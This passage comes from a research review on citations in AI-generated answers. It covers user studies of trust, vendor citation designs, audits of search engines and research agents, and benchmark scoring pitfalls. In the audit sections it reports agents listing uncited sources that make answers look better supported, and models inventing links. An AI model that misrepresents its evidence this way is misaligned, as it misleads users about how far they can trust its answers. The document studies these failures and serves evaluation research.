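Some of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that they found answers with sources more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because there were no links. Links can therefore influence people who never open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025) by adding citations unrelated to the answer.

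In one experiment, 303 people each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in GPT-4's answers from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five. For some of those with citations, the software cited the top web search results for the answer, and for the rest it cited random pages found for other people's questions.

Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, although they trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Each citation was a number, and moving the mouse over it revealed the web address. People did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%.

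When people did look at random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (the averages were 7.55 and 7.73, not a significant difference). Glancing at the address may have been enough to remove the unearned trust. But people may also have looked because they already doubted the answer, which is how Ding and colleagues interpret their finding that people gave lower ratings to the answers they checked.

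The study measured trust and didn't test whether people caught errors. Participants asked their own questions, so the study had no set of answers known to be wrong. Trusting a correct answer isn't a mistake, but a random web page is no reason to trust it more. The *Search Arena* analysis of people's preferences found a similar pattern.

### Who checks, and when

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found no sign that people opened citations mainly when an answer was wrong, a habit that would make citations a good safeguard. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, along with answers from a chatbot that was right half of the time. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

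Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages (not other AI tools) for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People were less likely to open these pages if they trusted chatbots more, and more likely to if they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. Whether the chatbot was wrong made no detectable difference.

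The same beliefs affected accuracy. People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot did better when it was wrong but worse when it was right, because they also rejected good answers. Knowing more about chatbots and AI helped people find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, and didn't significantly reduce their accuracy when it was right. People also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot wrote in a warm style with emojis.

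People preferred to run their own searches, and the chatbot's links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages they opened, so the links had little chance to help. Opening more ordinary pages did not predict higher accuracy, while consulting other AI tools did. This doesn't mean that web pages are generally useless for checking, because Yazan and colleagues had written most of the questions to be confusing, with several conflicting sources online, and chose the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results.

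The conditions probably encouraged more checking than usual, because people had installed a tracking extension and had a web search button below the chatbot. Being watched may also encourage checking. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT while explaining their thoughts to a researcher on a video call. They opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment.

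In surveys, people describe themselves as fairly careful. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. In that survey, 70% of respondents said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Among those who answered a question about checking its output, about 75% said they checked it at least some of the time, for instance by comparing it with other online sources.

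These survey responses are compatible with the low checking rates in the experiments. Someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say they check some of the time. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 42% of the people who saw citations looked at one at least once, but people looked at citations for only 9.8% of the answers. People may also check an answer against other websites, which wouldn't count as opening its citations. The survey suggests that most people know they should check, but it can't show whether they check the answers that need it.

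Kelley and colleagues also found that people disliked general warnings about AI mistakes and responded better to advice to check the results. The survey didn't test whether such advice leads people to catch more errors.

### Why some aids helped and others misled

The aids differed in whether they gave people a reason to reject a wrong answer. A passage from the article can show that the study took place in Scotland when the answer gives a different location. An explanation usually includes only points in favour of the answer, and a highlight shows which facts the model used but not what it overlooked.

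One exception in Kim and colleagues' results supports this account. Three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, then gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People found the right answer 30.3% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 16.7% when it was consistent. Only three questions had inconsistent explanations, so other features of those questions may have contributed. But the result suggests that even the model's own text can help people if it contains visible evidence against the answer.

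It also matters whether the model that wrote the answer chose the material people used to check it. Irons and colleagues selected the passages by keyword search, so the model did not influence which parts of the article people saw. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the same model wrote the solution and chose the highlights, so a fact it had missed in the question also went unmarked. People could still see the third field goal, but the highlights drew attention to the other two.

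Citations in grounded answers fall between these cases because their text comes from a source, but the model often chooses which text to cite. If a model misreads a sentence and cites it, an exact quotation lets the reader see the mistake. If it overlooks a sentence that contradicts its claim, its citations probably won't reveal the problem. Two things might help with such errors: having a separate search choose some of the passages, and using a second model to look for opposing quotations, an idea from Menick and colleagues.

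Some of the differences come from whether people used the aid. Irons and colleagues left out articles for which participants had not opened enough of the supporting information, so their figures show what an aid does for people who use it. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of offering links to everyone, and most people ignored them. If only a quarter of readers open a source, even a very helpful one can have only a modest average effect on the errors readers catch. Highlights need no click, so they influence everyone who reads the answer, whether they help or mislead.

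Evidence behind a link can reassure people who never read it, as the random citations did. More people would read the evidence if interface designers showed it beside the answer, but it takes up space, which is one practical reason to keep it short.

### The size of the passage

None of these experiments compared citation granularity by giving some checkers single sentences and others paragraphs as evidence for the same claims. The comparison between three paragraphs and a full article comes closest. It suggests that people can check claims with much less text than a full article, but it doesn't show whether less than a paragraph would be enough. Slobodkin and colleagues found that people checked answers faster against short fragments than against whole documents, but the answers differed between the two conditions, and the study didn't test whether people caught planted errors.

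Irons and colleagues' results also suggest that the best amount of text depends on the claim. For simple details, such as where a study took place, all three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations and somewhat more accurate than people with passages, though the second difference could be due to chance. People with passages accepted fewer of these longer answers than people with the full article. If people sometimes couldn't confirm a summary from three paragraphs, they would probably be unable to more often with a single sentence.

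Researchers could measure the effect of passage size by giving people the same right and wrong claims with citations of one sentence, one paragraph or a whole page, and recording how long they take and which errors they catch. Some errors should be visible in the cited sentence, and others only in the surrounding text. People with one-sentence citations might catch the first kind fastest but miss the second kind most often. If so, average accuracy would depend mainly on how common each kind of error is.

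## What deployed systems show

Companies that offer cited answers have had to choose a passage size, although the best size for readers is still an open question. Their documentation shows that they chose different sizes, and outside audits show how often the resulting citations support the claims they accompany. These audits cover products that people use, but they can rarely show why one product does better than another.

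### Sentences, blocks and whole pages

Anthropic and OpenAI give developers different defaults. As of late 2026, Anthropic's software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences for Claude to cite, according to the company's *Citations*. Developers who want other units can supply the document in blocks, which the software doesn't divide further. Anthropic suggests this for lists, transcripts and finer citations. Developers could also make blocks of four or eight sentences, the sizes that usually scored best in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

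Claude writes only a reference to the cited passage, and the software looks up the wording. This prevents the copying errors that Yeginbergen and colleagues saw when models typed out quotations themselves.

OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, compares three units of citation. Citations to whole documents are imprecise. Line ranges show the exact supporting text but are "more difficult for the model". The guide recommends the middle option, a block such as one paragraph of a contract, as the best default for most systems. The recommendation agrees with Wang and colleagues' results, but OpenAI gives no measurements to support it.

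The guide also advises developers to have the model name only the source and let software work out the exact lines to highlight, because asking the model for both too early tends to cause formatting errors. Zhang and colleagues' Coarse-to-fine method similarly gives the model long passages and the reader short ones. However, OpenAI's standard instructions put citations at the end of a paragraph unless the paragraph is long, so readers may have to work out which sentence each citation supports.

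For web search, OpenAI and Google mark the exact stretch of the answer that a citation covers, but they identify the source only by the web page's title and address. In Google's example, one citation links the sentence about Spain beating England in the Euro 2024 final to an Al Jazeera article. Another of Google's formats can link one stretch of the answer to several pages. Unless the developer adds an excerpt, the reader has to find the relevant passage on the page, as people did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The choice between sentences and paragraphs therefore matters mainly for tools that answer from documents a user supplies.

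OpenAI requires developers to show web citations as prominent, clickable links. It also offers a list of every page the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. Some of the uncited pages may contradict the answer.

### Citing during and after writing

Companies use both orders that researchers have compared. Claude cites as it writes when it answers from supplied documents. OpenAI's guide also has the model insert citation markers as it writes, and recommends markers similar to those in its models' training data. The guide warns that unfamiliar formats cause citation errors, especially on difficult tasks or when the model can do little reasoning. Zhang and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the drop in correctness when models had to cite.

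Anthropic has used post-hoc citation for long reports. Its June 2025 post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that sends other agents to search and combines their findings. A separate agent then goes through the documents and the report to find where citations belong. Anthropic writes that this ensures proper attribution for all claims, but the post gives no figures for how often it succeeds.

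Google sells post-hoc citation as a separate service. *Check grounding with RAG* describes software that compares a finished text with up to 200 source texts and returns citations in less than half a second. The software treats each sentence as one claim and gives no citation if the sources support only part of the sentence. For example, "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", written about *Titanic*, gets no citation because only Winslet was in the film.

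This rule keeps out citations that only partly support a claim, but it doesn't help the reader find which part of the claim is right. Developers can also set a threshold between 0 and 1, with a default of 0.6. A higher threshold produces fewer but stronger citations without changing the answer.

| Product | Smallest source unit | When it cites |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, supplied documents | One sentence, or the developer's own block | During writing |
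| Claude, research reports (2025) | A specific location in a document | After writing |
| OpenAI, recommended format | A block | During writing |
| Gemini, web search | A web page | Not stated |
| Google, grounding check | Part of a supplied text | After writing |

### Four search engines in 2023

In an early audit of such products, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines in February and March 2023: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The questions included past Google searches, new posts from a Reddit forum, debate topics and essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. They trained 34 people to judge the answers. Three people independently judged each answer in a sample of 250, and pairs of judges agreed more than 82% of the time.

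| Search engine | Usefulness (out of 5) | Fluency (out of 5) | Sentences fully supported | Citations that support their sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 4.40 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 4.43 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 4.51 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 4.59 | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 4.50 | 4.48 | 51.5% | 74.5% |

YouChat left most of its sentences without support, which lowered the average to 51.5%. The other three engines averaged 65%. Even in the best engine's answers, the citations didn't fully support about three sentences in ten.

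### Usefulness and citation quality

The engines with more useful answers tended to have less precise citations, with a correlation of −0.96. The four averages in the table reproduce this correlation, so it is based on only four products, whose usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 points. It is still the best-known evidence from real products that usefulness and verifiability conflict. Citation coverage doesn't show the same pattern. Among the three engines other than YouChat, those with more useful answers also had more sentences that their citations fully supported.

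The pattern also reverses when the comparison is between types of question instead of products:

| Type of question | Usefulness | Sentences fully supported | Citations that support their sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search with a short answer on Wikipedia | 4.62 | 63.4% | 77.4% |
| Google search with only a longer answer there | 4.55 | 53.6% | 74.8% |
| Google search with no answer there | 4.52 | 53.4% | 73.5% |
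| All other questions | 4.43 | 47.8% | 72.3% |

Here the more useful answers have better citations on both measures, probably because some questions are easier. If a web page states the answer directly, an engine can give a useful reply and cite it correctly. Neither table shows how changing only an answer's citations would affect its usefulness.

Liu and colleagues attribute the link across products to copying, because copied text almost always has support but may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat repeated statements about biological evolution. Its sentences were also the closest to their sources, with a word-overlap score of 44, compared with 22 to 30 for the others.

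Copying explains why Bing Chat differs from the other three systems, but not how those three rank. YouChat's sentences overlapped with their sources more than Perplexity's did, yet YouChat's citations were less precise and its answers slightly more useful.

Fluency is another possible explanation, because the four engines rank in the same order on fluency as on usefulness. A company with a better writing model and a worse citation system would have produced YouChat's results even if neither affected the other. The products also differed in how they searched the web, and NeevaAI declined to answer 23% of the questions while the others answered almost all of them.

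A company could test whether better citations make answers less useful by randomly assigning users to different citation formats while keeping the model, search system and page design the same. Worledge and colleagues (2024) came closer to this experiment by rewriting the same answers in several forms. They found that Gemini's citations could have been better without making its answers less useful.

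### Research agents

Research agents search many times and write long reports, which gives readers far more to check. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited the research modes of ChatGPT, You.com, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini, along with several ordinary AI search engines. They based their measures on 16 common failures that participants had identified in an earlier user study.

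The researchers used scripts to collect answers from the products' websites. GPT-5 then split each answer into statements and judged whether each listed source supported each statement, which took about 80,000 judgments. People repeated 100 of these judgments, and their labels correlated with GPT-5's at 0.62, which is only moderate agreement.

Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the research agents. For You.com's agent, 74.6% of statements had no support in any of the sources it listed, and for Perplexity's the figure was 97.5%. The Perplexity figure is hard to reconcile with a citation accuracy of at least 40%, because all the accurate citations must have belonged to the remaining 2.5% of statements. Perplexity's agent probably left most of its statements without a citation. The software couldn't read about 15% of the web pages, often because of a paywall, so a statement that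 relied on one of them could count as unsupported.

These results don't show whether citations have improved or worsened since 2023. Liu and colleagues used people to judge whole sentences, while Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used a model to judge smaller statements from different products.

The audit also found that many reports on debate questions gave only one side, including 54.7% of those from GPT-5's research mode, 63.1% from You.com's and 94.8% from Copilot's. Checking citations one by one would miss this fault, because every citation in such a report could be accurate and the reader would still not see the opposing evidence. Some systems also listed sources that they never cited in the text, which made the answers look better supported than they were.

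Another weakness is the quality of the sources. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that early versions of its research agent chose content farms, sites designed to rank highly in search results, over more authoritative sources such as academic PDFs. *Synthetic Sources?*, an audit from May 2026, investigates whether AI search engines cite pages that AI wrote. Earlier audits had not examined this, according to the paper.

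### Dead and invented links

A source has to exist to support a claim. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*) found that agents that cite more also produce more bad links. They tested about 23,000 links from two research agents and eight models with web search, all answering the same 100 research questions in English and Chinese.

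The researchers counted a link as dead if it returned an error or didn't connect, except for errors that usually mean a site is blocking automated visitors. They then looked for dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed. If not, they classified the link as invented. This would also count real pages that the archive never saved as invented, so it is doubtful that the estimates are lower bounds, as the paper claims.

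| System | Links per question | Dead links | Invented links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, research agent | 113 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI, research agent | 41 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 4 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17 | 8.5% | 3.2% |

Both agents had a higher share of dead links, which include invented ones, than any of the simpler search models. Google's agent invented links almost three times as often as Google's search models, but OpenAI's agent invented them less often than any of OpenAI's search models. The agents' combined rate of invented links was 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for search models, but nearly three-quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent.

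The share of bad links did not rise steadily with the number of citations. GPT-4o gave only four links per question and invented 8.8% of them, a higher share than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave 17. In a second test, three newer models answered 2,177 questions from specialists in 32 fields. GPT-5.1 gave the most links, 46 per question, and 8.5% were dead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 28, of which 9.4% were dead, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11, of which 4.2% were dead. Gemini's low rate is consistent with the idea that models cite more accurately when they cite less, but GPT-5.1 gave more links than Claude and a smaller share of them were dead.

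Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend addresses from several pages into one that looks plausible, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited. They couldn't check either idea because they had no access to the companies' systems. As with the search engines of 2023, the products differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of citing more.

The researchers wrote a small program that tests whether a link works and gave it to three models, which could then replace their own bad links. On 435 questions, GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6.1% to 0.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 4.9% to 0.8%. Most dead links were therefore a design fault that the companies could have fixed without making their answers less useful. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, but most of a sample of these worked in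 an ordinary browser.

A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Benchmarks that measure support generally assume that the cited pages exist. Rao and colleagues give the example of DeepResearch Bench, which measured citation accuracy of 78% to 94% for research agents.

The audits also cover systems that companies have since replaced. By late 2026, OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.2 Astra for research that involves many searches, and none of these audits tested it.

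### How often people open citations

The research company Ipsos asked a nationally representative sample of people in the UK what they would do after receiving an AI answer. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports the results for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers that launched the study:

| Where the answer appeared | Said they would click at least one link |
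|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26% |
| Google Search with an AI summary | 34% |
| Google's AI Mode | 37% |

For ChatGPT and Google Search, the question was about links to media sites. Respondents reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they actually do. The ChatGPT figure happens to match the 26% of answers for which people opened a link in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the ChatGPT figure is a share of people rather than answers. People may also click to read more about the subject rather than to check a claim.

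Publishers have an interest in these results. They lose visitors when people stop at the AI answer, and low click rates strengthen their case that AI companies benefit from their work without sending readers back. That interest is a reason to be cautious about Reeves's interpretation of the figures, but it doesn't make the survey wrong.

Data on actual visits point the same way but are less specific. The AOP's study found that referrals to leading UK publishers' sites fell by an average of 7.1% in the first half of 2025. Other changes in search or in the news could have contributed to the fall, and the figure doesn't measure how many people who saw a citation opened it. The AI companies' click records would measure this directly, and would be more useful if they also showed which answers were wrong.

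Almost 40% of people who used AI Mode daily said they finished their search there, compared with about a quarter of those who used it once a month. Reeves takes this as a sign that familiarity makes people complacent, but people who were already satisfied with AI answers may simply use them more.

About a third of people felt no need to click when they completely distrusted the source, and about the same proportion felt no need when they completely trusted it. When people trusted the source, a respected publisher's name was enough to make the answer credible to them, whether or not the article supported it.

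## How evaluation choices reveal or hide the trade-off

Audits of deployed products can't isolate how much designing for human checkers reduces model performance, because the products differ in many other ways. Controlled experiments can, but their results depend on the passage size, the outcomes scored, the text used to check claims, the definition of support, and the measure of reader effort.

### Fixing one passage size

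Most benchmarks compare models at a single passage size. Wang and colleagues found that the choice of size can change which model looks best. The table gives citation F1 for statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, with the four datasets weighted equally.

| Model | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 | *k* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.551 | not given | not given | 0.738 |
| Llama-8B | 0.536 | 0.547 | 0.548 | 0.523 |
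| Llama-70B | 0.398 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.656 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.393 | 0.694 | 0.773 | 0.761 |

GPT-OSS-120B comes last with two-sentence passages and first with 16-sentence passages, while Llama-8B drops from second to last. Five of the six pairs of models change order between the two settings.

Llama-8B's early lead over the two largest models depends heavily on LongBench-Chat, the small dataset that also distorted some of the other results. At *k* = 2, Llama-8B scored 0.545 on it, compared with 0.129 for Llama-70B and 0.167 for GPT-OSS-120B. Without that dataset, Llama-8B's lead at *k* = 2 shrinks from about 0.14 to 0.05 over Llama-70B and 0.06 over GPT-OSS-120B, and the model still trails both at *k* = 16. On MultiFieldQA, it scored below both at every passage size. The scores are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Llama-70B at *k* = 2 runs from 0.22 to 0.61, which includes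 the scores of all three other models.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a benchmark with sentence-level citation would rank Llama-8B above both larger models, but Llama-8B ranks last in their own pooled scores. A benchmark normally reports one score for all statements, and on that basis the order at *k* = 1 was GPT-OSS-120B (0.631), GPT-OSS-20B (0.596), Llama-70B (0.520) and Llama-8B (0.472). When Wang and colleagues chose the passage size separately for each task, every score rose, but the order stayed the same except for a virtual tie at the top (0.734 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.732 for GPT-OSS-120B). Passage size reordered the models on statements that cite a lot of text but hardly affected their overall ranking.

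The method of averaging can also change a ranking. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) tested how well eight models classify errors in scientific citations. The models ranked differently on macro-F1, which gives each type of error equal weight, than on micro-F1, which gives each citation equal weight. The paper recommends reporting both.

A fixed setup can also shrink a real difference between models without reversing it. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, gave 20 models the same 500 HotpotQA questions, once with ten full paragraphs and once with a shortened version of the text. With the full paragraphs, the best model answered 31.8 percentage points more questions correctly than the worst. With the shortened text, the gap between the same two models was 7.8 points, because the weaker one gained 23.8 points and the stronger one lost 0.2. They call the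 share of the gap that remains "upgrade retention":

retention = gap with shortened text / gap with full text = 7.8 / 31.8 ≈ 25%

The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about zero to 38%. Average accuracy rose by 7.4 points, so someone who tested only whether shortening helped would have missed its effect on the comparison. Another shortening method, EXIT, raised the average by only 1.7 points but kept 84% of the gap. The study measured answers and not citations, but as with passage size, the remedy is to test the models in more than one setup before attributing a result to the models themselves.

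### Scoring only citations or only answers

An evaluation that scores only one outcome can make a harmful design look harmless. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) provides examples in both directions. Qwen2.5-7B answered 944 questions from ASQA after software had shortened the retrieved text in different ways. Some methods kept parts of the source unchanged, while RECOMP summarized it. In the table, correctness is the share of the expected short answers that appeared in the response, and an automatic judge compared the citations with the original text.

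| What the model read | Share of the original text | Correctness | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything retrieved | 100% | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Highest-ranked text | 20% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Selected sentences | 11% | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| RECOMP summary | 8% | 0.29 | 0.12 |

An evaluation that measures only citations would show the highest-ranked text as a clear improvement on reading everything, and the selected sentences as about as good. It would miss that correctness fell by about a quarter with the highest-ranked text and by more than two-fifths with the selected sentences. An evaluation that measures only correctness would favor the summary, which lost the least of the shortened versions, but would miss that citation precision against the source fell by three-quarters.

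The benefit of keeping only the highest-ranked text also depended on the dataset. On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, a similar reduction in text lowered citation precision from 0.48 to 0.39. Results from ASQA alone would have suggested a general trade-off between good citations and correct answers, which Mody's QASPER results don't support.

In the passage-size experiment, only one of the four models produced its best citations and its most correct answers at the same passage size. Llama-8B, for example, produced its best citations at *k* = 8 and its most correct answers at *k* = 1. The mismatch mattered little because correctness barely changed with passage size, but Wang and colleagues could establish that only by scoring both citations and correctness. They point out that scoring correctness alone would have shown almost no effect of passage size.

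### Checking against a summary or the source

When a system shortens its sources before answering, its citations may point to the shortened text. An evaluator then has to decide whether to check the claims against that text or the original. Mody checked them against both. The table shows the share of unsupported claims when each method aimed to cut the text to a quarter of its length. The LLMLingua-2 method deletes words the model seems not to need.

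| Method | ASQA, shortened text | ASQA, original | QASPER, shortened text | QASPER, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECOMP summary | 17% | 88% | 50% | 95% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 51% | 90% | 65% | 91% |
| Selected sentences | 46% | 46% | 48% | 48% |

On ASQA, RECOMP has the fewest unsupported claims of the six setups Mody tested, including the one without any shortening, when its answers are checked against its summaries, but the second most when they are checked against the original text. Selected sentences score the same either way, because each one comes with a record of where it appeared in the source.

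Asked how many state parks there are in Virginia, one model answered 34 and cited "Document 1", which gave that number but was a summary written by RECOMP, with no link to the original page. In another case, the model answered that the retrieved documents didn't mention who had killed a particular person, and cited a summary containing the same statement. Both answers agree with the cited text, but neither gives the reader a way to check the original. Because short summaries are quick to read, citing them could produce very good results on time to verify while hiding the summarizer's mistakes.

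The 88% figure depends on how the software looked for support in the original. RECOMP doesn't record which sentences it used, so the software took the ten source sentences that shared the most words with each summary passage and kept those that an automatic judge rated as supporting the whole passage. On ASQA, it found at least one such sentence for an average of 41% of summary passages and treated the others as having no source. A passage that accurately combined two sentences would fail this test, because neither sentence alone supports all of it. The same judge chose the source sentences and scored the claims, so its mistakes could reinforce each other. Mody doesn't know whether the errors make the figure too high or too low.

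A stricter check accepted only recorded links to the source as support. RECOMP records no links, so 100% of its claims counted as unsupported by definition. This figure doesn't show that the claims were false or that the source didn't support them.

A second automatic judge found a similar gap on 100 questions from each dataset. With the source sentences unchanged, RECOMP's citation precision on ASQA was 0.78 against its summaries and 0.13 against the original text. On QASPER, it was 0.44 and 0.01. Nobody has checked the judgments by hand, so the true share of unsupported claims is unknown, but checking citations against a summary is a poor substitute for checking them against the source.

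The comparison also shows why studies should report how much text a model received. RECOMP's summaries were so short that, on QASPER, the model received about 1.5% of the original text when the setting called for 25%. Comparing methods at the same setting would therefore mix the effect of summarizing with the effect of giving the model far less text. Comparing passage sizes without controlling the total amount of text would create a similar problem.

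### Treating relevance as support

Citation precision favours long passages because one relevant part earns full credit, as the example with nine sentences and one block showed. Recall is supposed to correct for this, but Wang and colleagues took their judge's instructions from the benchmark, and these allow full marks when "most information" in the statement has support. When they scored 200 statements by hand, they were stricter and gave no credit for partial support.

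Small differences in scoring rules can change the scores noticeably. Mody found that an earlier version of the scoring software credited a citation that supported a statement on its own, even when the judge decided that all the statement's citations together did not support it. Correcting this lowered precision on ASQA from 0.56 to 0.51 for the model that read everything, without changing any of its answers.

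A statement can also go too far even when the cited passage is relevant and supports most of it. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called ForceBench. Each of its 198 items has a cited passage and two claims, one that the passage supports and one that is slightly too strong. For example, a passage reports that each Ebola patient typically infects about 1.5 to 2.0 other people. It supports a claim that gives this range, but not a claim that the number is 2.0. In other items, the stronger claim turns "may" into "will", an association into a cause, an old figure into a current one, or a finding about children into one about patients in general.

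A judge passes an item if it gives the supported claim a higher score:

score(passage, supported claim) > score(passage, overstated claim)

Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed 47.2% of the time when told to judge only whether the passage supported the claim, and 24.5% of the time when told to judge whether the evidence was strong enough for the wording. They failed 50.9% of the time when given instructions with irrelevant criteria, so extra detail in the question doesn't explain the improvement.

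Ties count as failures, so a judge can fail without preferring the overstated claim. The ordinary question allowed only three scores (0, 0.5 and 1), which makes ties likely, and a judge that rejected both claims would also fail. Counting the words that the claim and the passage share failed on only 32.8% of items, but this doesn't show that word counting judges evidence better, because its finer scale probably produces fewer ties.

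ForceBench uses passages selected because they invite overstatement, so its failure rates don't show how often judges make this mistake on ordinary answers. They do show that an answer may score highly for support despite containing the sort of error that a careful reader should catch. Wang and colleagues cite ForceBench when they concede that precision is more lenient for long passages, but it doesn't vary passage length and so provides no direct evidence on that point.

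A variation on ForceBench could test the effect of passage size. Suppose one sentence reports that patients who took a drug had more heart attacks, and the next adds that the study couldn't establish the cause. If the citation included only the first sentence, neither a judge nor a reader would see the caveat. Testing each pair of claims against the cited sentence, with and without its neighbouring sentences, would show how often short citations hide such caveats.

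### Measuring a reader's effort

Timing readers is expensive, so researchers often estimate their effort from the amount of text. LongBench-Cite, for example, uses snippet length. *MAPLE* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) goes further and measures how much a system narrows each cited sentence to the phrases a reader needs. Its benchmark contains 1,799 short summaries of particular aspects of melanoma trials, such as the treatment or its side effects. For each summary, a model must cite sentences from the trial's abstract and mark the relevant phrases in them.

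Evaluating only which sentences a model chooses can hide most of the differences between models. When Chu and colleagues scored 11 models on their choice of sentences, F1 scores ranged from 86.2% to 90.9%. When they scored the choice of phrases, the range was 66.1% to 84.5%.

Their estimate of saved effort is called verification cost reduction (VCR). For one summary, it is:

VCR = 1 − (length of the marked phrases / length of the sentences that contain them)

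The benchmark averages this over all summaries that have at least one acceptable phrase. A phrase is acceptable if it appears word for word in a cited sentence and the summary reflects its content. A VCR of 0 means the model marked whole sentences, and a value near 1 means it marked very little.

In the paper's sample abstract, a 21-word sentence describes the treatment in a lung cancer trial. The relevant phrases are "pembrolizumab 200 mg intravenously every 3 weeks" (seven words) and "lenvatinib 20 mg orally once daily" (six words). If we count words for simplicity, a model that marks both phrases has a VCR of 1 − 13/21, or about 0.38.

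If the model marks only the second phrase, VCR rises to 1 − 6/21, or about 0.71. The reader appears to have less to check, but the model has left half of the treatment unmarked. Chu and colleagues warn about this and recommend reading VCR together with phrase recall, the share of the annotators' phrases that the model found. Here, phrase recall falls from 1 to 0.5.

| What the model marks | Words to read | VCR | Phrase recall |
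|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 21 | 0 | depends on the matching rule |
| Both phrases | 13 | 0.38 | 1 |
| The lenvatinib phrase only | 6 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

VCR also leaves out any cited sentence in which the model marks no acceptable phrase. If the two drugs appeared in separate sentences and the model marked only one, the other sentence would not count. A summary with no acceptable phrases is also left out of the average, so failing completely on hard summaries doesn't lower a model's VCR.

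The benchmark's results include cases where VCR alone would be misleading:

| Model | VCR | Phrase recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 70.5% | 73.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 70.2% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.9% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.8% | 62.6% |

Qwen3-8B appears to save readers more effort than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it found fewer of the phrases they needed. Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.1 have nearly the same VCR, but GLM-5.1 is the better choice because it found more of the evidence.

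Even when reported with phrase recall, VCR doesn't measure effort directly, because Chu and colleagues didn't time anyone. A reader who sees only a marked dose can't tell which group of patients received it and may read the whole sentence anyway. In Slobodkin and colleagues' experiment, checking time fell far less than the amount of cited text, so the amount of text cut from a citation is a poor guide to the time saved.

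Checking time is informative only alongside the number of errors people catch, because readers can save time by checking less carefully. The students in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment seem to have done this when given highlights. Overall accuracy isn't enough either, since the break-even calculation showed that people can raise it by accepting everything.

### A study that could settle the question

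No study described here measures all of these outcomes together, and the following design for doing so is a synthesis, not a published protocol. Three of its parts come from proposals by Wang and colleagues: testing several passage sizes, recording how long people take to check each item and how often they succeed, and using post-hoc citation to separate writing an answer from choosing evidence. The remaining parts come from other experiments or address their weaknesses.

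Its central feature is to vary the passage size that the model uses separately from the size that the reader sees. Wang and colleagues changed only the first. Slobodkin and colleagues changed both at once, so their results can't show which change saved time or affected support. Three sizes for each would give nine combinations:

| | Reader sees the supporting sentences | Reader sees the paragraph | Reader sees the whole page |
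|---|---|---|---|
| **Model cites single sentences** | Short for both | Widened for the reader | Widened further |
| **Model cites four-sentence passages** | Narrowed for the reader | About the same for both | Widened for the reader |
| **Model cites 16-sentence passages** | Narrowed further | Narrowed for the reader | Widened for the reader |

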